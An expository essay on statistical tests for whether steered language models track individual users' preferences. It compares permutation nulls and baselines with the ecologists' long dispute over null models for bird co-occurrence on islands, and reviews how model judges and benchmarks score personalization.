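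They also reanalysed data on 82 alpine plant species at 75 sites. The link between snowmelt and how far a plant spreads sideways had a p-value of 0.002 when they shuffled sites and 0.361 when they shuffled species. Leaf area relative to leaf weight was strongly linked to snowmelt in both tests, but it was almost uncorrelated with spread, so it does not explain the false link. The species differed so much in their response to snow that even an unrelated trait could easily appear to explain some of the variation.

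A developer would make the same mistake by using 200 prompts on ten topics to claim that a user's steered model shares the user's preference for emotionally heavy topics. If emotional weight is a property of the topic, the 200 prompts provide only ten values of it.

Lepš and de Bello (2023), in *Differences in trait–environment relationships*, object to calling the ecologists' error rates inflated. The standard test measures whether the average trait of a community changes along a gradient, and the average can really change even if another trait is the cause. In their view, the mistake is to conclude that the measured trait drives the change. The same distinction applies to a steered model that happens to favour the user's preferred categories. The match is real and benefits the user, but if it arose by luck, the developer can't expect it with other categories or other users.

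### Two ways to shuffle

An analyst can account for the categories by shuffling scores only within them, so that a news item's score can move only to another news item. The category averages stay the same, so every reshuffled correlation includes whatever agreement exists between them. This restricted permutation tests the hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the person's preferences within categories. In the example where scores vary only between categories, every reshuffling gives the same correlation of 0.3, so p is 1. But if a category has subcategories, such as crime and romance within fiction, and the scores differ mainly between those, shuffling the whole category together repeats the original error on a smaller scale.

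Shuffling whole categories instead tests the hypothesis that the output is unrelated to which categories the person prefers. The simplest way is to correlate the output's ten category averages with the person's, then shuffle one set and recompute the correlation. The resulting null distribution has the correct standard deviation, 0.33, and a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. Having few categories limits how small the p-value can be, just as having few people does. With only two categories, such as benign and harmful, the p-value cannot fall below 1/2.

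Whole categories are exchangeable only if people have no common ranking of them. Suppose most people prefer benign tasks to harmful ones and fiction to tax forms. An output that follows this ranking will match an individual better than shuffled categories do, even if it doesn't track that person's own preferences. The analyst should therefore subtract the population's average for each category from both the person's ratings and the output's scores before shuffling. This tests whether the output follows the person's departures from the usual ranking. Even after the subtraction, shuffling the departures without regard to category would give too narrow a null.

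### How to keep a preference for a whole category

An analyst who subtracts the wrong averages can remove the preference being tested. Suppose most people prefer news to fiction, with average ratings of 60 and 50, but one reader prefers fiction.

| Item | Reader's rating | Minus the reader's own category average | Minus the population's category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel A | 82 | +2 | +32 |
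| Novel B | 78 | −2 | +28 |
| News story A | 42 | +2 | −18 |
| News story B | 38 | −2 | −22 |

Subtracting the reader's own averages, 80 for fiction and 40 for news, removes the preference for fiction and leaves only the small differences between the two novels and between the two news stories. Subtracting the population's averages instead preserves the preference.

Now suppose a steered model predicts 70 for both novels and 50 for both news stories. Its deviations from the population's averages are +20 for the novels and −10 for the news stories, which correlate with the reader's deviations at almost 1.00. If the analyst instead subtracts each profile's own category averages, the model's deviations are all zero, and it appears not to track the reader's preferences at all. An analyst who treats shuffling within categories as a test of all tracking will get the same false negative.

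Gilg and colleagues provide a real example, in which a language model played different characters. They subtracted the default assistant's average liking for each topic from each character's, which left every character with a different pattern across topics. The mathematician's three favourite tasks were two maths problems and a coding problem, and its three least favourite were all fiction. Subtracting the mathematician's own average for each topic would have removed most of what distinguishes it.

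### Separate scores between and within categories

The correlation between two sets of deviations can be split into two parts. When the categories are equal in size,

r = r_between √(ρ_xρ_y) + r_within √((1 − ρ_x)(1 − ρ_y))

r_between is the correlation of the category averages, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each profile's own category averages. If half of each profile's variance lies between categories, the total correlation is 0.3 both for an output with r_between = 0.6 and r_within = 0 and for an output with those two values reversed.

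A correlation of 0.6 is much stronger evidence within categories than between them. With ten categories, a correlation of 0.6 between category averages (r_between) has a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, whereas a correlation of 0.6 within categories (r_within), across 200 items, is eight standard deviations above chance. Which correlation matters depends on the use. A news app selects topics for each reader, so r_between matters. r_within matters for an AI assistant, because the user has already chosen the topic by asking a question and the model only has to select among replies about it. A developer should therefore report both correlations separately, testing r_between by shuffling whole categories and r_within by shuffling items within them.

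### Holding out whole categories

A developer can also fit the steering on some categories and test it on others, to see whether it has learned anything about the person that applies beyond the categories it was fitted on. Holding out single items is a weaker check, because other items from the same category remain in the training data. Ter Braak and colleagues had this problem when they used cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, to choose which links between traits and environment to include. The chosen model contained useless links in 851 of 1,000 simulated datasets when they held out sites, and in 2 when they held out species.

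Gilg and colleagues sorted their tasks into 14 topics and fitted their probe for the assistant's preferences on 13 of them at a time. On familiar topics, its predictions correlated with the preferences at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. On held-out topics, the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872, so most of the probe's accuracy did not depend on being fitted on the topic. But the researchers pooled the predictions for all 14 topics before computing the correlation. A probe that ranked the topics correctly but could not rank the tasks within them would also produce a positive correlation. Computing the correlation separately for each held-out topic would rule out this possibility.

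Success on new categories can also come from preferences that most people share. *PersRM-R1* (2025) treats a personal reward model's accuracy on unseen genres of writing as evidence that it learned the principles behind a person's preferences rather than the topics in its training data. A reward model that had learned only what most readers like would also transfer to new genres, so the personal model needs to be compared with an average-person baseline on the same genres. Wang and colleagues built their users' vectors from conversations about topics trending on Google and tested them on newly sampled topics. A new topic can still belong to an old category, such as sport, and a vector for what most users like could also pass this test.

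*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports results separately for new user profiles and for familiar profiles on new topics. These are separate problems, because a system that learns each user's style thoroughly but needs a lot of data to do so could do well on new topics for familiar users and badly on new users.

Failure on a held-out category may be a false negative, because one person's preferences can depend on the topic. A user may want short answers about cooking and long ones about law. If the developer fits the steering on cooking and tests it on law, the steering will fail even though it learned a real preference. *EXACT* (2026) proves that when preferences shift with the topic, pooling a user's examples across topics gives estimates that stay biased for some topics, however many examples there are. Using only examples from the relevant topic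 removes this bias, but a test on held-out categories provides no such examples. A developer should therefore also report results for the categories used in fitting.

### Tests within categories

Some recent evaluations break down their results by category. Gilg and colleagues divided the task pairs in their steering experiment into benign, harmful and mixed pairs. Pushing the model towards one task and away from the other moved its choices across nearly the full range in all three groups, so the steering vector did more than shift choices between benign and harmful tasks. When both tasks were benign, pushing towards one without pushing away from the other had only a small effect. The researchers suggest that the model already valued most benign tasks highly. An average over all pairs would have hidden this limit on the effect.

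Wang and colleagues tested whether their vectors help a model follow a stated preference after a long unrelated conversation. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose in all seven domains, by 1.2 to 6.9 points, so the gain wasn't confined to one popular domain such as travel.

The clearest evidence on categories comes from Romanova and colleagues, whose model sorted news articles with the help of six earlier articles from the same user. When they replaced the six articles with just their category labels, a user's own labels gave 8.7 points higher accuracy than a random user's, which is 86 percent of the 10.1-point gap they had found with full articles. Compared with hiding the history, showing it raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the correct category appeared among the six articles and lowered it by 0.7 points when it did not.

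The history thus helped mainly by indicating which categories a user tends to write about. This can be a real fact about the person, like the reader's preference for fiction, so the result doesn't mean that the model ignored the individual, but there is little evidence that it tracked individual preferences within categories. For new users, histories assembled from other people's articles in the same categories did slightly better than the user's own, by 0.4 points (uncertainty interval −0.5 to 1.5).

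*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses such a comparison when choosing which of a user's records to give the model. It replaces each record with matched records from other users and measures how much more the user's own record helps. This advantage counts only if the user's records together do better than no records. Without that condition, a set of records that made the replies worse could get credit because other users' records made them even worse.

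## The ecologists' dispute over how much structure a null should keep

Shuffling items within categories and shuffling whole categories preserve different features of the data. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about how many such features a null should preserve, using tables of species and islands instead of people and replies. Tests detect patterns in random data when the null preserves too little of the real table, and miss real patterns when it preserves too much.

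### Birds that never share an island

In 1975, the ecologist Jared Diamond described the birds of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Some pairs of similar species, such as Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove, never shared an island, although their ranges overlapped. Their islands alternated like the squares of a checkerboard. Diamond concluded that competition for limited resources could keep such species apart.

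Chance also produces such pairs. If two species each live on 6 of 41 islands, chosen at random, they share no island 36 percent of the time. A later dataset for the Bismarcks contains 150 species, which form 11,175 pairs. Many of those pairs would share no island even if the species did not compete.

In 1979, Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff proposed a way to estimate how many pairs of species would never share an island by chance. They made a table with a row for each species and a column for each island, and put a 1 wherever the species was present. Then they generated random tables and counted the pairs that never shared an island. Every random table kept the actual number of islands per species and species per island, and no species appeared on an island with far more or far fewer species than the islands it actually inhabited (Zhang 2020, *The use and limitations of null-model-based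 hypothesis testing*).

One way to randomize a table while keeping its totals is to make many small swaps. If species A lives only on the first of two islands and species B only on the second, they can trade places without changing any row or column total. Connor and Simberloff found that many real tables resembled the random ones, and concluded that the tables were not strong evidence of competition.

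### The objections and the answers

Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied in 1982 that the totals might themselves result from competition. Suppose two species would each live on 10 of 20 islands without competition, and would share five of them by chance. One species then drives the other out of those five, so the loser keeps five islands and the two share none. Under a null that keeps the loser's present total, the expected overlap is 5 × 10/20 = 2.5 islands, so competition appears to have reduced the overlap by 2.5 islands when it actually reduced it by five.

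Two other ecologists, Colwell and Winkler, named this problem the Narcissus effect in 1984. They were concerned with the pool of species from which a null draws. If competition has already eliminated some species from an archipelago, a null that draws only on the survivors will underestimate the importance of competition.

Diamond and Gilpin also objected that Connor and Simberloff had averaged over all pairs of species. Doves may compete with each other but hardly with hawks. In the Bismarck data, only 102 of the 11,175 pairs belong to the same genus. If competition made each of these 102 pairs share two fewer islands, the average over all pairs would fall by only 0.02. Ecologists call this the dilution effect.

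Connor and Simberloff's side accepted this criticism. In *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013) looked for competition only among species in the same genus or the same guild (species that use similar resources). They also conceded that their original table had left out geography. Two birds at opposite ends of an archipelago never share an island, but their islands don't alternate as they would in a checkerboard. They therefore counted a pair as a true checkerboard only if the species never shared an island, had at least one island group in common, and had ranges that overlapped more than chance would predict.

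In the Bismarcks, 27 pairs from the same genus never shared an island, but 17 of these pairs had ranges that did not overlap. Two of the other ten met the new definition, but neither did when the researchers required an overlap that chance would produce less than 20 percent of the time. The Solomon Islands had 23 pairs from the same genus that never shared an island, and none was a true checkerboard. Vanuatu had no such pairs.

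Connor and colleagues estimated that the test had only a 54 percent chance of detecting a single true checkerboard in the Bismarcks and a 75 percent chance of detecting three. It could easily have missed one or two, but with only ten candidate pairs, it can't have missed a widespread pattern. By the weaker definition, the Solomons also had 60 checkerboards between species of different genera. Diamond and Gilpin themselves had argued that such species are unlikely to compete, so something other than competition must be able to produce the pattern.

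The new null also has a version of the Narcissus problem. It allows species to move only within the island groups where they occur, because barriers to dispersal separate the groups. In 11 of the 27 pairs, the two species live in different groups, and the null keeps them separate. If competition had kept a species out of a whole island group, this test could not detect it.

According to the reply by Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2015), Diamond, Stuart Pimm and James Sanderson objected that year that analysing each archipelago separately, instead of the species' entire ranges, had led to a misreading of what determines those ranges. They also wanted maps of the ranges and information on vagrants, birds that stray outside their normal range. The two sides still disagreed after 40 years, but their conclusions had become narrower. Connor and colleagues claimed only that competition has little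 effect on which of these islands the birds inhabit, not that birds don't compete. They recommended field observations and experiments to find out which species compete.

### Nulls that find patterns in random data

Nulls with too few constraints have the opposite fault. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, contrasts the Narcissus effect, which produces false negatives, with what the ecologist Bastow Wilson named the Jack Horner effect, in which a null produces false positives by rejecting entirely random data.

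A year earlier, Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, measured how often both errors occur. A null can keep the species' totals exactly, keep them only on average, or ignore them, and it can do the same with the sites' totals, which gives nine nulls. Gotelli combined each null with four indices. The first counts the pairs of species that never share a site. The second, the C-score, multiplies the number of sites where only one species of a pair lives by the number where only the other lives, then averages the products over all pairs. A pair can therefore add to the C-score even if the two species share some sites. The third index counts the distinct combinations of species, and the fourth measures how much the number of species varies between sites.

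To estimate false positives, Gotelli used four methods to generate random tables from data on 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands. The tests checked for deviations in both directions, with a 5 percent threshold for each, so a sound test should have rejected about 10 percent of these tables.

| What the null keeps | Random tables rejected with the C-score | Average over the indices |
|---|---|---|
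| Neither total | 76% | 49% |
| Each site's total | 77% | 70% |
| Both totals, on average | 56% | 40% |
| Each species' total, and each site's on average | 27% | 14% |
| Each species' total | 8% | 6% |
| Both totals | 10% | 6% |

Keeping the species' totals made the most difference. Without this constraint, a null treats rare and common species as equally common, so ordinary differences in abundance look like a pattern in how species live together.

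Gotelli also tested whether fixed totals hide real patterns. He started with an artificial table of 20 species, in which 100 of the 190 pairs never shared a site, and gradually scrambled it. With both totals fixed, the C-score still detected the pattern until he had randomized about half of the cells. The count of pairs that never share a site did much worse, because one stray occurrence can remove a pair from the count. The C-score result only partly answers the Narcissus objection, which was about tables where competition had changed the totals, because every site in Gotelli's table had the same number of species.

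The real finch data show how much depends on the null.

| | C-score | Pairs that never share an island |
|---|---|---|
| Real finches | 3.79 | 91 |
| Expected if the null keeps neither total | 7.21 | 71.2 |
| Expected if the null keeps both totals | 2.75 | 89.3 |

Compared with the null that keeps neither total, the finches have more pairs of species that never share an island, which suggests competition, but a far lower C-score, which suggests the opposite. Finches that live on only one or two islands probably explain much of this contradiction. They never share an island with most other species, which raises the count of pairs, but because they live on so few islands, their products in the C-score are small. With both totals fixed, the count of pairs is not significantly different from expected (p = 0.24), but the C-score is significantly higher (p < 0.001), which suggests competition.

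Keeping totals fixed also had a large effect in research on nestedness. A table is nested if the species on species-poor islands are subsets of those on richer ones. Some ecologists attributed this pattern to species dying out in a regular order. *Statistical challenges in null model analysis* (Gotelli and Ulrich, 2012) reports that most real tables look significantly nested when the null ignores both totals, but only about 10 percent do when it keeps them. Widespread species and rich islands are enough to produce the pattern. Gotelli and Ulrich accept that every added constraint makes a real effect harder to detect. They would rather miss a real effect than report a false one, because their data are observational and most ecologists would not invoke a biological mechanism for a pattern that chance could produce.

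### Can a benchmark choose the null?

Researchers in many fields, including microbiome studies, have adopted Gotelli's method of testing nulls on artificial tables. Molina and Stone (2019), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, argue that the method cannot identify the right null. They first object to the term "false positive". By definition, a test with a 5 percent threshold rejects 5 percent of the tables that its own null generates. If it rejects more than 5 percent of the tables made by another recipe, it has correctly detected that the recipe is different. This objection is partly about words, because Gotelli's random tables contained no interactions between species, and an ecologist who inferred competition from one would still be wrong.

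Their charge of circularity is more serious. A benchmark favours whichever null most resembles the recipe for its artificial tables. A null's success on those tables proves little unless ecologists know that the recipe is realistic, and if they know that, they should use the recipe itself as their null. Three of Gotelli's four recipes kept each species' total, as did all the nulls that produced few false positives.

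Molina and Stone advise researchers to choose constraints based on what they know about the system, and then the index most likely to detect the effect they expect. Researchers can then relax the assumptions gradually, for example by letting the totals vary within measurement error, and check whether the conclusion changes. A reader of *Another round in Diamond vs. Simberloff* (2013), a blog post about the birds, proposed a more direct check, in which ecologists would simulate competition and other processes and see whether any test can tell the results apart.

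### Nulls, controls and baselines

Connor and Simberloff described their null as a substitute for the control group in an experiment. Zhang, a philosopher of biology, rejects the comparison. In a well-run drug trial, the two groups differ only in whether they take the drug, but a random table differs from a real archipelago in many ways besides competition. For example, closely related birds tend to be equally good at crossing water. This brings them to the same islands, while competition keeps them apart. The two effects could cancel, so that the real table matches the null even though the birds compete. In Zhang's view, a match shows that chance could have produced the pattern. This is still a useful check on ecologists who assume that only competition could.

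Another philosopher, William Bausman, distinguishes null models from baseline models. A null model tests whether a process contributed to a pattern at all, while a baseline model measures how much the process adds to what other processes explain. In research on steering, reassigning outputs among people creates a null model, because it tests whether the outputs depend on the person. The average-person baseline works as a baseline model, since nobody supposes that a steered model averages people's answers to produce its outputs.

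### The two totals in a table of people and replies

A developer's data can be arranged like the birds' table, with people as rows, replies as columns and a 1 wherever a person approves of a reply. The column totals then show how popular each reply is, and the row totals show how readily each person approves.

Suppose a steered model predicts such a table and is scored by the share of cells that match the person's answer. Half of the replies please 90 percent of people and the other half please 10 percent. If the model has learned only how popular each reply is, and its predictions have the right totals but are otherwise random, it is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cells. Now suppose all replies are equally popular, but half of the people approve of 90 percent of them and the other half approve of 10 percent. A model that has learned only how readily each person approves also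 scores 82 percent.

The null baseline for these scores depends on which totals the analyst keeps when shuffling the predictions.

| What the shuffling keeps | Baseline for the model that knows popularity | Baseline for the model that knows who approves easily |
|---|---|---|
| Neither total | 50% | 50% |
| Each reply's total | 82% | 50% |
| Each person's total | 50% | 82% |
| Both totals | 82% | 82% |

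If the null fixes each reply's total, a model gets no credit for predicting which replies are popular. If it also fixes each person's total, the model gets no credit for predicting people's general tendencies. The model can then beat the baseline only by predicting how particular people react to particular replies. It may still be predicting group preferences, because the totals don't capture differences such as nurses liking one set of replies and lawyers another.

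The totals can also reflect the preference the developer wants to test, just as a bird's total can reflect competition. If all the items in a test are poems, a person who dislikes poetry will reject most of them. Under a null that keeps this person's total, the dislike counts as a general tendency, and the model gets no credit for predicting it. The analyst can avoid this by including other kinds of item.

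A reply's popularity depends on whose answers the analyst counts. In a sample of programmers, nearly everyone may prefer terse replies, a preference that most other users don't share. The model gets no credit for matching that preference if the null preserves popularity within the sample, but it does if the analyst calculates popularity from all users. Either pool is legitimate, but a claim about "what sets this person apart" has to specify the comparison group.

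Dilution occurs in these tables too. Suppose a model's predictions of how a person deviates from the average correlate with the truth at 0.6 on 10 items and at zero on 190 others. If deviations vary equally on all items, the overall correlation is 0.03. Chance correlations across 200 independent items have a standard deviation of 0.07, so 0.03 is indistinguishable from chance. On the ten items alone, a correlation of 0.6 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. A developer can test such a subset separately if they had a reason to choose it before seeing the scores. Connor and colleagues could do this with the birds because Diamond had defined the guilds decades earlier.

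### Baselines that absorb the preference

In the worked example with shared and individual parts, a perfect output correlates at 1.00 with the person it was made for and at 0.75 with a stranger, a gap of 0.25. Suppose half of the variance of the individual part is common to everyone in the person's group, such as people with the same occupation. The profiles of two members then have a covariance of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so they correlate at 3.5/4 = 0.875. If the developer uses another member as the control, the gap falls to 0.125, although the output is still perfect.

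If the individual parts of the person and the control correlate at r, a perfect output has a gap of (1 − r)/4.

| Control | Correlation of individual parts (r) | Score with the control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stranger | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Member of the same group | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| User with nearly the same tastes | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

If scores vary equally under all three controls, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. A study large enough to detect a gap when the control is random strangers can therefore easily miss the smaller gap when the control is similar users.

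The developer still needs a comparison within the group to show that an output follows more than the group's tastes. But reporting only that comparison gives the perfect output no credit for matching the tastes the person shares with the group.

#### Control users with similar histories

Some developers choose control users whose histories resemble the target user's, to rule out the possibility that the steering follows only the topics in the history. But people's histories result partly from their preferences. A user who reads about cycling every week probably likes cycling, and so does the user with the most similar history. A more closely matched control user therefore shares more of the target user's preferences. This may partly explain why Romanova and colleagues found only small advantages over similar users' histories.

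#### Baselines built from demographic details

A developer can also predict each person's answers from details such as age, religion and politics, and count only what the steered model adds to those predictions. Suppose a user is vegetarian for religious reasons. A baseline that includes religion already predicts this, so the model gets no credit for reliably suggesting vegetarian recipes, even though most people don't share that preference. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of 19 studies, such a baseline could have accounted for about half of the model's de-meaned R².

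Such a baseline suits a narrower question. If a company already has its users' demographic details and wants to know whether collecting their conversations would improve the replies, it should compare a model given both with one given only the demographic details. If the two perform equally well, the conversations added nothing, but both models may still track how a user differs from most others.

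#### Prompts that the person chose

The unsteered model's replies to a person's own prompts can also reflect the preference. If a user always adds "keep it brief", the unsteered model will write briefly, and a steering vector for brevity will seem to have no effect. The same problem can arise when users ask about things they like, as when a jazz lover asks about jazz. To test whether the steering contains the preference, the developer can give every user's steered model the same prompts, without instructions such as "keep it brief". The users' own prompts are still the better test of whether steering improves the replies people actually receive, so a developer who wants to make both claims needs both sets of prompts.

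### Developers can randomize and ecologists cannot

Ecologists can't rerun the history of an archipelago without competition, but developers can run a similar experiment on steering. A computer randomly assigns each user a reply written with either the user's own history or someone else's, and the user rates the reply without knowing which history was used. The quality of the users' questions, their general tendencies and their groups then differ between the two conditions only by chance. The developer doesn't have to guess which of these features a null should keep, because a permutation test can repeat the random assignment.

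This design provides the control that Zhang finds missing in ecology. It also avoids the circularity that troubles Molina and Stone, because the developer knows exactly which procedure assigned the histories. A third condition with no history would show whether the other user's history does harm.

A developer who randomizes still has to decide how much the control should have in common with the user, because the other histories can come from random strangers or from people in the same occupation. The developer also can't randomize people's preferences. A nurse's tastes, job and reading developed together, as the birds' ranges did, so the experiment can't show whether the nurse likes brief replies because of the job.

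### Which constraints to keep

Under the rule in Gotelli's 2001 essay, a null can keep any structure that the data and the biology justify, as long as it excludes the mechanism that the researcher wants to test. For steering, this means keeping a feature if it could raise the match score without tracking individual preferences and isn't part of the claim. A reply's popularity among all users meets both conditions. A person's general tendency to rate high or low also meets them if the claim is only that the model can choose between replies for the same person, but not if the claim is that it forecasts exact ratings. The analyst should keep group membership fixed to support a claim about tastes within the group, and let it vary for the broader claim that the steering suits this person better than it suits most others.

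Two users may have similar histories because they like the same things, or because the same events were in the news when both signed up. When the analyst can't tell which, they can report one null that keeps the similarity and one that doesn't. Gotelli recommends this for ecological data because the comparison shows which assumption the result depends on. For steering, an analyst could use three nulls, each keeping more structure than the last.

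| Outputs swapped among | Explanation that a clear gap makes unlikely | What may explain a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
| All users | The output does not depend on the person's data | No tracking, or too few people to detect it |
| Users in the same group | The output follows only the group | Tracking of tastes that the whole group shares |
| Users in the same group with similar histories | The output follows only the group and the topics in the history | Tracking of tastes that the similar users share |

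If an output passes the first test and fails the third, the developer can claim that it depends on the person's data, but not that it captures anything that distinguishes the person from similar users. Reporting only the third test would suggest that the steering had failed. If the developer reported only the first, readers couldn't tell whether the steering reflected more than the person's occupation.

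Gotelli concedes that running several nulls makes the p-values harder to interpret and tempts researchers to look for the null that supports their view. A developer can resist that temptation by listing the nulls before seeing any scores and publishing every result. The p-values won't always rise as the nulls get stricter. For example, the finches' C-score gave no sign of competition under the null that kept neither total, but highly significant evidence of it under the null that kept both.

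## Who or what scores the fit between a response and a person

A null baseline can keep the right structure and still mislead if the match score measures the wrong thing. Suppose Ana dislikes tables, but a language model reads her old conversations and writes a profile that lists tables as something she likes. A developer steers an assistant with this profile and gives the same profile to a second model that judges the replies. The judge scores Ana's table-filled replies above those written for Ben. If the same happens for every user, the true assignment of replies to users beats nearly all reassignments, even though Ana's replies go against her actual preference.

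### When the steering and the scorer share information

If the developer had mixed up the profiles beforehand, so that Ana had Ben's, Ben had Carla's and Carla had Ana's for both steering and judging, matched pairs would have won by the same margin. The permutation test correctly rejects its null, but it shows only that the outputs depend on the profiles, not whether the profiles fit the people.

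The gap between the judge's score and the person's own view depends on how accurate the profile is. Suppose an output's deviations from the average correlate at 0.8 with the profile's deviations, which in turn correlate at 0.3 with the person's. If the output is related to the person only through the profile, its correlation with the person is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A judge that scores the output against the profile would still give 0.8, even if the profile were made up.

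Using the same data to steer and to score has the same effect. Suppose 100 users don't care about tables, and each chooses at random between a reply with a table and one without, 20 times. A developer steers towards the kind each user chose more often. By chance, that kind makes up 59 percent of a user's choices on average, so a user's own steering matches 59 percent of those 20 choices, while another user's matches 50 percent. A permutation test would find this gap highly significant. On 20 new choices, both would match 50 percent on average.

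### A judge that reads the user's profile

In the UPSHIFT experiment by Wang and colleagues, each simulated user's LinkedIn profile shaped both the steering and the scoring. One language model received the profile and generated requests for revisions, and the researchers computed the user's vector from those revisions. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also received the profile. The profiles contain biographical and professional facts but no statements about how the person likes replies to be written. If both models associate accountants with a preference for tables, the vector can score well even if real accountants have no such preference. The experiment can still show that a vector carries a simulated user's consistent preference over to new topics, but that preference may differ from the real person's.

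On the smaller model, the best setting had an Elo score of 1605, against 1364 for no steering. Under Elo's formula, that 241-point lead implies winning 80 percent of comparisons. The best setting's lead over other users' vectors was 32 to 72 points, which implies winning only 55 to 60 percent. On the larger model, it led no steering by 250 points and other users' vectors by 37 to 105 points.

If the two leads on the smaller model are comparable, another user's vector would have produced 70 to 87 percent of the gain, perhaps because many users ask for similar changes to a first draft, such as more detail. Wang and colleagues list response length as a control but report no length-adjusted result. They still attribute the gains to the user-specific direction.

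The figures may not be comparable. The 241 points are an average over 40 users, and the 32 to 72 points come from only five of them. Elo ratings also depend on which alternatives are compared and how often. Each judgment can move a rating by up to 32 points, so by a rough calculation a single user's rating fluctuates by about 50 points around its true value, and an average over five users by more than 20. The smallest leads could be mostly noise, although the lead was positive in every setting the researchers tried.

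Another of their comparisons suggests that the scales differ. For all 40 users, the judge compared replies written with the vector added and with it subtracted, and the largest gap on the smaller model was about 240 points. On the scale of the main experiment, subtracting the vector would give a rating of about 1365, the same as no steering. Steering a model away from what a user wants should make its replies worse than not steering it. But this comparison left out the unsteered model, so its ratings can't be compared directly with the others. Wang and colleagues could have avoided the problem by including the unsteered model, the user's own vector, other users' vectors and the average vector in one set of comparisons.

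### A preference model that writes the instructions and grades the replies

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) scored most of the fit with a statistical model instead of a language model. They used about 115,000 Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how much users value accuracy, length, tables, links and other features, and how much these tastes vary. They drew 100 simulated taste profiles from the estimated distribution and turned each profile's strongest departures from the average into at most four instructions, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 prompts once without instructions and once with each profile's instructions.

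| Tastes used to score the steered replies | Mean gain over no steering (logits) | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The intended user's | 1.1 | 68% |
| The average user's | −0.02 | 49% |
| Another user's | −0.01 | not given |

Logits are the units of the choice model, in which a gain of 1.1 turns even odds into odds of three to one. Apart from a term for accuracy, a user's gain is

gain = Σ (β_k + ν_k) Δx_k

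where β_k is the average taste for feature k, ν_k is how the user's taste departs from it, and Δx_k is how much steering changes the feature. The researchers wrote the instructions from the same ν_k that they used to score the replies. Each instruction that Gemini obeys moves the feature in the direction of ν_k, so it adds a positive amount ν_kΔx_k to the intended user's score.

The experiment could still have failed if Gemini had ignored the instructions, changed other features for the worse or become less accurate. It did none of these enough to cancel the gain. But the experiment could not show whether real people dislike what their estimated tastes predict they will like.

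The low scores under other users' tastes are also partly a result of arithmetic. The instructions contain only departures from the average, whereas Wang and colleagues' vectors also contain whatever most users ask for. The gain is linear in tastes, and other users' departures roughly cancel, so the average gain over many other users must be close to the average user's gain. The last two rows of the table are therefore almost the same test. Gains can still vary widely between users when the mean is near zero, because a reply with a table suits the other users who like tables and annoys those who don't.

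Links account for 42 percent of the gain. The average user is nearly indifferent to them, but their estimated value varies more between users than that of any other feature. The choice model assigns value to a link whether or not it works, and Fradkin and colleagues note that some of the links added by steering may not work. If links were worth nothing, steering would still win 61 percent of comparisons.

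Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated model scores every policy, that they collected no new human votes, and that all their results assume a user's tastes persist from prompt to prompt. The model treats each vote as if it came from a different person, so it cannot separate lasting differences between people from one person's changing wishes. For example, someone who wants links in travel advice but not in a poem adds to the estimated variation in taste. If only half of that variation persisted, instructions based on a user's tastes for one prompt would produce about half the gain on the next.

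Steering with tastes inferred from 40 simulated choices per user recovered 63 percent of the gain from steering with known tastes. This drops the unrealistic assumption that a developer knows a user's tastes exactly. But the same preference model generated the choices and graded the replies, so the experiment measures how fast a developer could learn a user's tastes if the model were right.

### Benchmarks with answers derived from the profile

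Some benchmarks test the scorer directly. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models and reward models a user's profile and asked which of two replies the user would prefer. They took 18 sets of values from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and combined each with 16 sets of style preferences. The profile determines the correct answer. For example, a user who values religion should prefer the reply that is more favourable to it.

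Across 165,888 comparisons, the best models were less than 75 percent accurate when given the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. They exceeded 99 percent when given only the relevant statements. But Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from the relevant statements, so that selection largely explains the high figure. The gap still suggests that the models had trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile. The six models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

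The benchmark also paired a reply that fitted the user's values with one that fitted the user's preferred style. When the prompt did not say which should take priority, all six models favoured style, by 33 points on average. A judge with this bias would reward an assistant that copied a user's preferred tone but contradicted the user's beliefs.

A model that fails such a test cannot apply a profile reliably and shouldn't be used to judge steered replies. Passing is weaker evidence that a model can judge them, because no person made the choices that count as correct. The researchers assigned the style preferences, so the respondents may not share them. Ghate and colleagues also concede that people's preferences depend on context and sometimes conflict with their stated values.

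High agreement between models and humans can have the same limitation. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model judge and human annotators preferred the same reply in 97.5 percent of 2,830 pairs after scoring the replies against the same personalized list of criteria. The model therefore applied the criteria much as the annotators did, but neither had to predict which reply the person whose criteria they used would choose.

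### How well model judges predict individual people

Accuracy is much lower when people make the choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of replies for harmlessness or helpfulness, with "neutral" as a third option. Language models then predicted each annotator's choices on other pairs.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
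| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Model without examples from the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Model with the annotator's own examples, average of 64 settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended setting, including the annotator's spoken reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

He and colleagues predicted annotators' held-out choices more accurately from an annotator's own examples than from other annotators' examples, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. This is good evidence of weak tracking, since the predictions were scored against the person's own choices. But they did not significantly beat always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. The retest ceiling is also unknown, because no one was asked to repeat their judgments.

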